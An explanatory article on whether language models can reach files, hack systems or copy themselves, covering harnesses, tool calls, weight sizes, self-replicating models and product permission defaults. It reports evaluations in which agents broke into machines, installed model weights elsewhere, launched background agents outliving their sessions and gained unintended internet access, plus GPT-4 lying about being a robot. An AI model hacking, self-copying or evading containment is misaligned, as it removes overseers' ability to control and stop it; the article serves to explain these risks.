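# Can language models access files, hack systems or copy themselves?

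## What a language model is and what runs around it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Some models can reportedly break into computer systems and, in simplified tests, copy themselves, but many people conclude that a chatbot cannot do either, or touch files, because it is only an input-output system. In July 2025, when a story spread that OpenAI's o1 model had tried to copy itself to outside servers, NewsX quoted a reader who replied that AI "doesn't have these hacking administrative abilities". A year later, OpenAI (2026) reported that models it was testing had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*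 that some models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests at the AI company Anthropic.

The description of the model in that claim is correct. In ADD / XOR / ROL's *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), a blog post, Halvar Flake describes a language model strictly as a function that generates sequences of words and stops when nobody runs it. Flake thinks it is confused to say that such a function has values or a will to survive. But Flake is not surprised that people worry about AI agents as a security threat, because the set-up amounts to "a randomized sequence generator fed into your shell" (a shell is the program through which a computer accepts typed commands). In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, also doubts that chatbots have any instinct for self-preservation,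 but she warns that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage while merely playing a role.

So the claim's conclusion doesn't follow from its premise. The model only turns text into text, but another program may read that text and act on it, depending on the product.

### One message, from keyboard to reply

Suppose a user types "Which file in my project folder is the largest?" into a chat window. The text goes first to the harness, which some writers call scaffolding. This is the ordinary software around a model that feeds it text and carries out actions specified in the model's output. The harness puts the question below a system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the company, and adds any earlier messages in the conversation. It then joins all of this into one long string, with special markers to show where each turn begins and ends.

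Software then splits the string into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model can take into account only what fits in its context window, which in 2026 holds from about 8,000 tokens on some older services to a million or more. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes the model itself as a transducer, which takes in one sequence of tokens and outputs another.

A program called the inference server runs the model. It loads the weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and uses them to calculate what should follow the tokens. The weights are stored on a disk as ordinary files, but the files are large. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has about 122 billion weights, on two graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Qwen is an open-weight model, so anyone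 can download its weights. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude keep the weights of their main models on their own servers, and outside programs reach those models through an API, an interface that accepts and returns text.

Each calculation gives a probability for every token that could come next. The server picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. If *c* is the context and *y₁* to *yₙ* are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

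P(y₁, …, yₙ | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The process repeats until the chosen token marks the end of the reply. The harness then turns the tokens back into text and shows it on the screen.

In a plain chat, nothing else happens, and no step in the process looks at the project folder. The reply may be a request for a list of files, or it may contain a plausible-sounding file name. The exchange doesn't change the model's weights, so when the user writes again, the harness has to send the earlier conversation along with the new message.

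If the harness has a tool that runs commands, it adds a description of the tool to the same string. The model can then generate a tool call, which is text in a fixed format for requesting an action. The harness recognises the format, runs a command that lists the files, adds the result to the string and calls the model again. This time the reply can draw on real file sizes, and the user sees a single answer even though the model has run twice.

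An agent is a model that a harness runs in such a loop until a task is finished. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the loop as the most basic part of an agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) treats a plain chat reply as the loop's minimal case, with one model call and no outside action. On a benchmark of software repairs, Pan and colleagues' agents averaged between 23 and 41 model calls per task, depending on the harness.

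A language model needs few additions to do almost anything a computer user can. The basic agent in Pan and colleagues' experiments has a single tool, a command line, which lets it read and write files, run programs and start other agents. Commercial harnesses, the software that runs around a model, offer more. According to *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both made for programmers, give a model file access, a command line and web search. The paper summarizes the relationship as agent = model + harness. Product names can make the model and the harness easy to confuse. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

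The commands have to run on some machine, and a careful operator runs them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to limit which files and networks an agent can reach. Pan and colleagues ran every test in a container, a walled-off software environment, with at most 40 gibibytes of storage. An agent that lists "the project folder" in such a container gets the container's folder, not one on the user's laptop, unless someone has connected the two.

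### Access, capability and propensity

People who argue about what AI "can do" often treat three separate questions as one: what a system has access to, what it can do with that access, and what it does without being asked.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "access" for whatever lets an AI system act on things outside itself, such as an internet connection, cloud computing or tools. It distinguishes access from what the system is able or inclined to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses email as an example. A system with no way to send email cannot use its ability to deal with people by email, however well it writes.

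A model's access depends on how somebody configured the machines, and operators can be wrong about what that access is. In July 2026 Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on evaluations in which the prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet. The test environments did have an internet connection, because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Models can also gain access during a run, as they did when OpenAI's test environment gave them no direct internet access and they obtained it anyway. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* argues that the harness, not the model, determines how an agent acts. That is a fair account of the design, but it is true only while the sandbox contains the model.

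Capability is what a system can do when someone tells it to. It depends heavily on the harness as well as the model. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The agent solved 36.0% of them with one ready-made harness, and 57.3% when the researchers wrote out that harness's strategy as plain instructions and gave these to Codex. Part of the gap may come from a poor fit, since the ready-made harness had been developed with a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. A failed test shows only that one model failed with one harness and the prompts the testers tried. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Its example is a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when asked in Morse code, which nobody noticed until after its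 release.

Propensity is what a system tends to do without being asked, and a dramatic demonstration can be poor evidence of it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4, stuck on a captcha, went to the odd-jobs site Taskrabbit, hired a person to solve it and lied about being a robot. Quanta Magazine checked the transcripts and found that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone and had supplied the Taskrabbit account, a false name and a credit card. The researchers also dealt with the worker on its behalf and prompted it when it lost track of the task. The model contributed only the excuse, a claim to have poor eyesight, after an instruction to use a false identity.

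Although a language model is a mathematical function, researchers have to measure its propensities by running it and counting the results. The product formula above gives the probability of any single reply, a calculation Flake calls trivial. But the chance of *some* harmful reply is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful sequences, and nobody knows how to specify those except by example. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that measuring propensities can work for narrow traits such as risk aversion. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance. Tendencies also show in what a model declines to do. Air and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to break into a test machine and install a copy of a model there, and it refused in 46 of 82 runs. They left the refusals out of their success rates, which is reasonable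 for measuring capability but would be misleading for forecasting behaviour.

The vocabulary varies between publications. *The Loss of Control Playbook* uses "affordances" for most of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls access. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out with the tools and resources it has, so the term includes access. Under that definition, disconnecting a model from the internet reduces its capabilities, whereas under the more common one the model keeps them all but can't use those that need a connection.

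### What counts as file access, hacking and self-copying

When a user uploads a PDF for a chatbot to summarise, the harness puts the file's contents into the prompt, much as if the user had pasted them. The chatbot does not open anything on the user's disk. The University of Central Florida's introduction to generative AI likewise describes uploads as files included in the prompt. File access in the fuller sense means the system can list, open, change or delete files that nobody gave it. It also matters whose files they are, because an agent with complete control of an empty container and an agent with free use of a company's shared drive both have file access.

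Hacking means getting into a computer, an account or a store of data without the permission of whoever runs it. Finding a flaw in software is not hacking by itself, and defenders routinely do it to repair the flaw. Someone still has to turn the flaw into an exploit, a working means of taking advantage of it. The benchmark ExploitGym tests only that step. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that it gives an agent a reported flaw, drawn from 898 real cases, and scores whether the agent can build the exploit.

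Breaking into a defended network is harder still. The attacker must find the flaw without a report of where it is, and must contend with monitoring software and a security team. Air and colleagues' agents had to find the flaw themselves, but each target had a single easy one and no layers of defence. A high success rate against such targets is much stronger evidence that agents can break into neglected machines than that they can break into a bank. Some break-ins need no flaw, because the attacker has obtained the passwords, keys or digital tokens (credentials) that give access to an account or machine.

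Self-copying, or self-replication, means setting up a second working instance of the model without human help, with its own weights on a machine that can run them. Most of the confusion about self-copying comes from the word "itself". Pan and colleagues write that their agent can use the command line to start a new instance of itself and hand it part of the task, but this only starts a second session. If the model is an online one, both sessions send their text to the same company's servers, where the weights stay, and both stop if the company switches the model off. Air and colleagues count the weights, the harness and the prompt as the things to copy. They score a success when the copy answers requests, at which point it needs nothing further from the original. RepliBench, a set of tests built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, covers extracting the weights and running them elsewhere,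 as well as obtaining resources and keeping the copy running for a long time.

By this definition, some of the best-known results are not quite self-copying. Claude and GPT models cannot transfer their own weights, so in Air and colleagues' tests they installed Qwen's instead. This measures whether they can set up a model on a machine they have broken into. Qwen's weights are easy to get because they are public, and in a few runs the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the machine it was on. A closed model would first have to get its weights out of its owner's servers.

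## Limits that come from how a model is built and run

The loop that produces a reply is one function, which the inference server evaluates again and again. The real limits on a language model follow from what goes into that function and what doesn't. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes it out in full. A simplified version has two lines:

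z = F(θ, x)

P(next token = v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_w exp(z_w / τ)

Here *x* is the context, *θ* are the weights, and *F* is the calculation the network performs with them. The result, *z*, is a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 to 100,000 entries. The second line turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The operator chooses the temperature, *τ*. A low temperature favours the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads the probability more evenly.

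In Krishnamurthy's worked example, the vocabulary has three words and the context is "The dog chased". The network gives "cat" a score of 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 66%, 24% and 10%. At 0.5, they become 86%, 12% and 2%. If the random draw picks "cat", the network repeats the calculation with the same weights on the longer text. The user's prompt is just the beginning of this sequence and has no special status.

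In practice, the server keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Some systems also draft several tokens at once and then check the draft against the model's own predictions, as *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) describes. These methods save time, but the function still uses only the weights and the context, neither of which includes a disk, a clock or a network connection.

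### Reading its own weights

A language model uses its weights in every calculation, but they aren't in the text it processes. Hintze (2026) writes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a language model normally "cannot read its own weights". Pasting them into the prompt wouldn't help much, because even at one token per weight, a model with 27 billion weights would need a context window 27,000 times the size of a million-token one.

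A model can't learn its final weights from its training text, because they don't exist until training ends. The weights would also be too large for the model to memorise. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models trained on random data until they could store no more had a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. Model files commonly use 8 or 16 bits per weight. At 16 bits, the file for the 27-billion-weight model holds 432 billion bits, while the model's capacity by this measure would be about 97 billion. A file compressed to 4 bits per weight would still be slightly too big, even if the model memorised nothing else.

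The argument isn't conclusive. Morris and colleagues' models had at most 1.5 billion weights, and weights with a regular pattern would take less space than random numbers. Researchers have also built small networks that output their own weights. *Neural Network Quine* (2018) trained one for this purpose (a quine is a program that prints its own source code). But *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) points out that a network can't output all its weights at once, because every additional output needs at least one additional weight. The quines avoid this problem by using an indirect encoding, and they still rely on outside software for the copying and training.

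Researchers have also tested whether models can report on their activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while processing text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the evidence mixed. In one experiment it covers, a model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can accurately report their internal states, but do so inconsistently. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open-weight models whether someone had altered their computation. Across 78,000 measurements, none of them answered better than chance, even though the necessary information was present inside the models. Even a correct report on a few activations would fall far short of a list of billions of exact weights.

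An agent with a command line and access to its own weight files can still copy them, because a copy command duplicates a file without the agent having to read the numbers in it. The agent could also print a few of its weights to the screen, and the harness would add them to the context like any other text. In the break-in experiments by Air and colleagues, the Qwen agents worked on the same machine as the server that ran them, so their weights were on a disk they could reach. The Claude and GPT agents' weights were not on the test machine.

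Running on a set of weights also doesn't give an agent their location, so it has to look for the files as any other user would. In nine runs, agents based on the older Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained full control of the target machine, but none found the weight files on its own host.

### Memory, running time and learning

The model can't store anything between calls, so the harness has to resend the conversation each time. OpenAI tells developers that each text-generation request is "independent and stateless". The resent conversation can include replies the model didn't write, as in an example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* where the developer wrote one on Claude's behalf. The model has no record of its own to check such replies against.

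OpenAI and Anthropic can also store a conversation on their servers. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default. Anthropic is testing "message threads" that expire five minutes after the last request and are deleted no more than an hour after the last use. The stored text still has to go back into the context each time, and OpenAI bills the earlier tokens as input again.

With a harness, a system can have a memory even though the model has none. An agent can write notes to a file and open them a week later. But those notes aren't stored in the weights, so someone who copied only the weights would get a model with the same abilities but no record of the task. When Air and colleagues had agents copy themselves from one machine to the next, each agent also passed on the original prompt.

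A model also does nothing between calls. Once a chatbot finishes its reply, no calculation is running, so no part of it is waiting or planning. This is probably the most reassuring of the limits, but a harness removes nearly all of that reassurance, because software can call a model just as a person can, every few seconds for days if someone pays for it. Anthropic sells a ready-made harness for long-running work. An agent can also start a program that keeps running after its own session ends, and that program can call a model. Air and colleagues' Qwen agents did this when they launched a second agent in the background to handle the copying.

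A model still stops when no person or program is running it. But a program on any machine with access to the model could keep it running, and people have to find the machine a copy runs on before they can switch it off.

Harnesses ease the limit of the context window but don't remove it. Text outside the window has no direct influence on the next token, which Krishnamurthy calls a "hard architectural constraint". The window must hold both input and output. One version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, has a 128,000-token window and can generate at most 16,384 tokens in a reply. On a long job, the results of commands fill the window quickly.

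A small context window makes long tasks less reliable, but they are still possible. A harness can replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, save details to files, or divide the work between agents that each start with an empty window. Air and colleagues divided the work for the Qwen models. One agent broke into the target, and another, with a fresh window, transferred the weights and set up the server. Even so, runs that failed after the second agent had started typically did so because the window overflowed or the transfer took too long.

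Finally, because the weights stay fixed in use, a chatbot that seems to learn a user's preferences over an afternoon is only drawing on a longer context. No conversation, however persuasive, can rewrite the model for the next user. A company may later train a new version on its users' conversations, but that is a separate process with its own software. (OpenAI says it doesn't train on data sent through its API without explicit consent.)

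An agent could start such a process itself if it had the weight files, training software and enough computing power. The process would produce a new file, and the running model would not change until something loaded the new version. Hintze points to experiments in which language models write their own training data and update their weights on it. An agent that works through an API can't update the weights of the model behind it unless the owner offers this as a service.

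### The size of a copy

Besides the weights, harness and prompt, a working copy needs an inference server and a machine with enough disk space and, for reasonable speed, enough memory on its graphics processors. The weights, which engineers also call parameters, take up nearly all the space:

memory in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Servers commonly transfer files to each other at 1 gigabit per second. A byte has eight bits, so a gigabyte takes eight seconds if nothing slows the connection.

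| Model | Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | Processors with 80 GB | Transfer at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 2 | 54 GB | 1 | about 7 minutes |
| 122 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) | about 1 | about 119 GB | 2 | about 16 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters | 1 | about 1,000 GB | at least 13 | about 2 hours 13 minutes |

The processor counts are minimums, because the same memory also has to hold the KV cache. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and for a large model with a long context it can take up several gigabytes. The 27-billion-parameter model leaves 26 GB free on one processor. The trillion-parameter model would leave only 40 GB free across thirteen processors, out of a total of 1,040 GB.

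Servers for this kind of work commonly hold eight processors, so the trillion-parameter model, which needs thirteen, would have to run across two linked machines. With Nvidia's newer H200 processors, which have 141 GB of memory each, one eight-processor server would be enough.

The expense is a fairly small obstacle. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting two 80 GB H100 processors at $5–8 an hour. At that rate, thirteen would cost about $33–52 an hour, roughly what a tradesman might charge. An agent would have more trouble getting an account and a means of payment, or finding suitable machines to break into. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable graphics processors.

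Transfer times don't offer much protection either. Transferring the trillion-parameter model over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about 22 hours, which is slow but feasible. Air and colleagues report that each complete replication took 30 to 60 minutes in their tests. They add that large file transfers and unusual processor activity could reveal an agent that is copying itself, though both are routine at companies that work with AI.

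Owners of the models that people worry about most mostly don't disclose how large they are. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated the size of such models by asking them 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, on the theory that each obscure fact has to take up space in the weights. Li calibrated the test on 93 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, and concluded that several closed models are plausibly larger than that. The estimates are rough, and the true figures could be three times higher or lower.

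xAI has been more open about the size of its models. Thompson, a commentator who tracks model sizes, quotes its chief executive as saying in November 2025 that Grok 5 has 6 trillion parameters and that Grok 3 and 4 are based on a model with 3 trillion. At one byte each, 6 trillion parameters would fill 75 of the 80 GB processors and take more than 13 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second. A thief who had already gained access to the parameters could manage that transfer. But the copy would need something like a small data centre to run on, and hardly any machine that an agent might come across would be large enough.

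### Why unused weights still take up space

Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The name Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for example, indicates that about 10 billion of the model's 122 billion parameters are active at a time. A working copy still needs all 122 billion, because different tokens use different parameters.

Such models use a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary network, every token passes through the same large block of calculations in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router. For each token, the router scores the experts and sends the token to those with the highest scores, typically two to eight of them. The layer then adds up their results, giving more weight to the experts that scored higher.

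The router chooses experts afresh in each layer, based on the token and its context, so nobody can know in advance which experts a text will need. The design therefore saves computation but very little storage. *MoE-CORE* (2026) calculates the storage required as the sum of the sizes of all experts in all layers, however few of them each token uses. *MoE-Spec* (2026) notes that when a server processes many tokens at once, together they can need nearly all the experts.

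Among the mixture-of-experts models in Li's study, the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number of active ones, so a copy that left out most of the experts would probably lose much of what the original knew.

However, the whole set doesn't have to be in the fastest memory. *MELINOE* (Raje, Nayak and Joshi, 2026) describes systems that keep some experts in a computer's ordinary memory and move them to the graphics processor when the router picks them. *KEEP* (2026) extends this to the disk, so a model can run on a machine whose memory is too small for it. The processor counts in the table therefore apply to running a model at normal speed.

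Running a model from disk is slow. If a machine had to fetch 10 GB of weights for every token from a disk that reads 5 GB per second, each token would take two seconds, and an agent that generated 50,000 tokens would need more than a day. Keeping frequently used experts in fast memory reduces the delay considerably. Raje and colleagues trained models to favour a smaller group of experts within each text, which increased speed by 1.2 to 3 times over efficient existing methods. A copy could therefore run on modest hardware, but its slowness would make it a poor hacker.

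### A machine that carries its own description

Copying a file seems almost too easy to count as reproduction. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann studied the harder problem of how a machine could build another as complex as itself.

Suppose the machine builds from a description. The new machine also needs a description if it is to reproduce, so the description would have to include itself, and the included one would have to include another, without end. Von Neumann solved this by using one description in two ways. A constructor follows it as instructions for building the new machine. A copier then duplicates it without interpreting it and adds the duplicate to the new machine. Living cells use DNA in much the same way, translating it into proteins and also replicating it, though biologists worked this out only after von Neumann had designed his machine.

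Hintze's paper, from November 2026, applies the idea to language models. Each model can produce a short computer program, which Hintze calls its genome. When outside software runs the program, it builds a new model with untrained weights, instead of copying the old model's weights, and trains it on the program's own text. The new model can then produce the same program. As in von Neumann's scheme, the program serves both as instructions and as text to be passed on.

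The first models were tiny, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, and stored only their own program. The simplest had a program of 1,791 bytes, about a page of text. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring programs in each. Between 14 and 15 of the 20 were exact copies. All the others contained errors that broke the program, such as a misspelling in the file name needed to find the new model. When Hintze added comments, which do not affect how the program runs, errors in them were harmless and later generations inherited them.

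That makes evolution possible. Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier, which reproduced itself exactly only 5.5% of the time, and gave every member the same amount of computing power. After 16 generations, the rate of exact copying was 92%. In another experiment, a line of replicators that carried a controller for a simple block-catching game evolved a perfect controller in 107 steps.

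A fair objection is that none of these models replicates itself, because a separate program, which Hintze calls the box, runs the code and draws the tokens. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* raises the same objection against neural network quines, which depend on machinery they don't produce. Hintze replies that no known organism would meet this standard, since a virus needs a host cell to do nearly all the work of copying it. This seems right, and it also applies to copying files. Whether the machinery belongs to the replicator matters less than whether it is available where the copy ends up. A copied weight file needs a computer with enough memory and an inference server, just as a virus needs a cell.

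The tiny models have no store of knowledge that they could escape with, so Hintze also tried the method on Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a real pre-trained model with 0.6 billion parameters. It was too small to write a working program of this kind, so Hintze first trained it to reproduce one. This parent model then generated a large amount of text, and a child model that started with random weights learned to match the parent's probabilities for each next token. The child also practised reproducing the program.

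The child model learned to pass on the program long before it learned much else. After about a billion tokens of training, most of the programs it produced worked. After two billion, which took about two days on an H200 processor, it had recovered only about a third of its parent's lead over random guessing on a set of benchmarks. Hintze can't tell from the data whether more training would close the gap, because a curve that levels off at 41% and a straight line fit equally well.

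Copying the file would have been far easier. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3-0.6B is 1.2 GB, which a 1-gigabit connection can transfer in about ten seconds, and the copy would be perfect. Perfect copies can't evolve, so they fall outside the scope of a paper about evolution. But someone worried about an AI system escaping has little reason to focus on an inferior copy that takes two days to make.

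Teaching does not require access to the parent's weight files, because the child learns from the parent's output. In principle, this might give a closed model a way around its owner's security, but the computation required makes that implausible for now. The computation for each token grows roughly with the number of parameters in use, so a model that used a trillion for every token would need about 1,700 times as much as Qwen3-0.6B. On a single H200, if the model could fit on one, a two-day run would take about nine years, and the child might still imitate the parent poorly. Hintze's method also needs the parent's probabilities for every possible next token, which a closed model's API may not supply.

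Hintze found that capable models can write a replicating program for tiny models. Five of the nine flagship models tested succeeded, as did two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters. The smallest model that succeeded had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. Hintze concludes that models small enough to copy by teaching can't yet write the program to do so, and that the method is technically and economically infeasible for large models. Copying a frontier model still requires obtaining its weight files and a place to run them.

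## What products let a model reach

Whether an agent can reach a file, including a file of weights, depends on the product it runs in. The companies behind these products publish detailed documentation, which is good evidence of how the products work because many programmers build on it and would soon notice a mistake. It is weaker evidence of how safe the products are, since the companies run or pay for most of the tests they cite. The documentation also goes out of date quickly. For example, in the second half of 2026, Anthropic began switching most of its Claude apps to a default under which software, instead of the user, reviews the model's actions.

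### A tool call, step by step

To let a model open files, a developer first writes a description of a tool, giving its name, its purpose and the details a request must contain, such as a file's location. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the API adds these descriptions to the system message in a format the model has seen in training. They take up part of the context window, and OpenAI bills them as input. OpenAI recommends starting with fewer than 20 tools, because models choose more accurately from a short list.

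In response to a user's message, the model might generate a call with the tool name "read_file" and the file name "report.docx". The harness checks whether its settings permit the action and, if they do, runs the code that opens the file. It then returns the contents to the model as text, labelled with the call's number.

The three largest American developers all describe the process this way. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* gives the example of a smart lamp. When a user asks for romantic lighting, the model generates a brightness of 25 and the setting "warm", and the developer's program has to adjust the lamp.

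These descriptions are accurate, but they shouldn't reassure anyone worried about what a model can reach. Although a model never opens a file itself, the effect is the same when the harness carries out its requests. Similarly, a library reader has access to rare books in a locked room if the librarian fetches whatever the reader requests.

The model still depends on the harness for its information, because it receives a tool's description and results but not the tool's code. One sample program in OpenAI's documentation includes an email tool that just prints the message on the screen and returns the status "sent". A model connected to that tool would probably tell the user that the email had gone out. It is more dangerous when a model makes the opposite error and treats real systems as part of a simulation, as Claude models did in the Anthropic evaluations.

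Companies also train models to use tools. Anthropic publishes standard tool descriptions for common jobs such as running shell commands, editing files and controlling a desktop, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used them. The customer's software carries out these actions, while Anthropic's servers carry out others, including web searches. A single request can lead to several searches before the customer's software receives an answer.

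### One request in four set-ups

Suppose a user writes "Summarise the report on my laptop". The result depends on the software that receives the message.

| Set-up | What reaches the model | Where code runs | What else the system could read | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare API call | The request | Nowhere | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chat app with an upload | The request and the report's text | Nowhere | Earlier messages, and saved memories if memory is on | Nothing on the laptop |
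| Chat app with a code sandbox | The request and whatever the code extracts from the report | A container on the company's servers | Other uploads, project files and connected accounts | Files in the container |
| Coding agent on the laptop | The request, lists of files and the report's text | The laptop | Potentially any file the user can open | Potentially any file the user can change |

In the bare API call, the model receives only the six-word request, not the report. It can ask for the text or make up a summary. The developer can give the model more access by adding a tool to the request. With Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Claude can run system commands and edit files within an API conversation, but it can't reach the laptop's files unless someone uploads them.

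When users upload a file, they do the step that requires file access themselves. The model works from a copy, so it won't pick up later changes to the original. The copy may also contain text the user hasn't noticed, such as a comment or a line in white type.

A code sandbox lets the system open the copy with a program. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* describes it as a private computing environment where Claude can write and run code. The code can process a long PDF without loading all of it into the context window, or turn the report into slides for the user to download. Users don't share sandboxes, and the original report stays unchanged. But on Anthropic's individual plans, the sandbox can connect by default to approved sites that distribute software.

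With a coding agent, the user doesn't have to upload files. For example, the user starts Claude Code in a folder on the laptop. The model generates a command to list the files, then another to open the one most likely to be the report. If the report is in a different folder, Manual mode requires the user's approval before Claude Code's file-reading tools can access it. Auto mode, which replaces most approval requests with an automated check, reads files outside the folder without requiring the user's approval, according to Anthropic's *How we approach security*.

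The agent's wider access can matter more than its access to the report. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured. A command that the user approves can reach protected university data or the keys to other systems. The agent runs on the laptop, but the model runs on the company's servers, so the harness sends the report's text there, as a chat app would. Only a model running on the laptop would avoid this.

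The boundaries between these set-ups are also disappearing. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its commands on Anthropic's servers but can reach folders on the user's computer through a desktop app, provided the user connects the folders and keeps the app open. Anthropic is now merging Cowork with its ordinary chat. The company says on its *Claude Cowork* page that every conversation "starts as a chat" and uses file access when the task needs it, with the user's permission. In late 2026, users therefore can't tell from the appearance of a chat window whether the system behind it can edit their documents.

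### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector links a harness to an outside service, such as an email account, a calendar or a company database. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to offer tools to a harness. A program called an MCP server gives the harness a list of its tools, and the harness puts their descriptions in the model's context. When the model generates a call to one of these tools, the harness forwards it to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. A developer can write one MCP server for a calendar and use it with many AI products.

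Some MCP servers run on the internet and others on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that a local server has the same permissions as any other program the user runs. Anthropic reviews connectors before adding them to its directory, but it doesn't audit the security of any MCP server. Installing a local server therefore requires about as much trust as installing an ordinary program, even though it may look like a small addition to a chatbot.

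Users can set limits for each tool. In the Claude apps, for example, a tool that sends email can be set to "Always allow", "Needs approval", "Always ask" or "Blocked". The setting covers only that tool, and Anthropic notes in *Get started with Claude Cowork* that Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have extra safeguards for tools that can destroy data. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, always asks for approval before it calls a tool whose description marks it as destructive. Claude's auto mode checks such tools or asks the user, even if the user has chosen "Always allow". These safeguards are sensible, but they depend on the connector's developer labelling the tool correctly.

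### Default settings in late 2026

Most people never change their software's settings, so the defaults are a better guide to typical access than feature lists are. The table shows the main defaults for three products. The Claude settings are mostly from November 2026, and the Codex settings are from June.

| | Claude apps, individual plans | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
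| Where commands run | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer | The user's computer, in a sandbox |
| Internet access for commands | Approved software sites | Subject to an automated check | Off |
| Files the agent can change | Its own, plus connected folders on paid plans | Almost any, subject to an automated check | The project folder and temporary folders |
| Who reviews risky actions | An automated check | An automated check | The user |

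Business customers often get stricter defaults. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, the code sandbox starts with no internet access for new organisations, and the Claude apps start in Manual mode. By contrast, the current version of Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan when someone uses it in a terminal or the code editor VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. When it runs unattended, it starts in Manual mode and refuses any action that needs approval, unless the developer has arranged for approval in advance.

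Codex is the more restricted of the two coding agents. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can edit files and run commands in the current project without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. OpenAI recommends this setting only for folders under version control, where programmers can undo changes, and suggests read-only access for other folders. Web search is on, but it uses an index of pages OpenAI has already collected instead of contacting the sites themselves, which makes it harder for a site to target the agent with a page written for it.

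Memory is now common in chat apps. Claude's is on by default for individual users and saves topics during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude can also search a paying user's old chats, and each search appears in the conversation as a tool call. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported that Claude's free users got memory in March 2026, when ChatGPT's free plan already had it. TechRadar's earlier comparison, *You can now give Claude access to memories of previous conversations*, said that ChatGPT used past chats unless the user opted out. Google's Gemini could also draw on the user's search history and Google account data, with the user's permission. A chatbot may therefore have a lot of information about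 a user without opening any files on their computer.

Browser control gives a model access to whatever the browser can reach. Claude's desktop app has a built-in browser, which Claude uses by default when a Cowork task involves websites. Users can instead let Claude work in their own Chrome browser, where it can see pages that require a login. A bank's website can't easily distinguish the agent's clicks from the customer's.

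Desktop control, which Anthropic calls computer use, gives the model wider access. The harness sends the model screenshots and carries out the clicks and keystrokes it generates. The app asks before Claude uses each application for the first time, but Anthropic warns that after that there is no sandbox between Claude and what is on the screen. Through an approved application, Claude can open, change or delete files in folders that the user never connected. The prompt that normally appears before a permanent deletion doesn't cover files deleted this way.

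### How well the limits work

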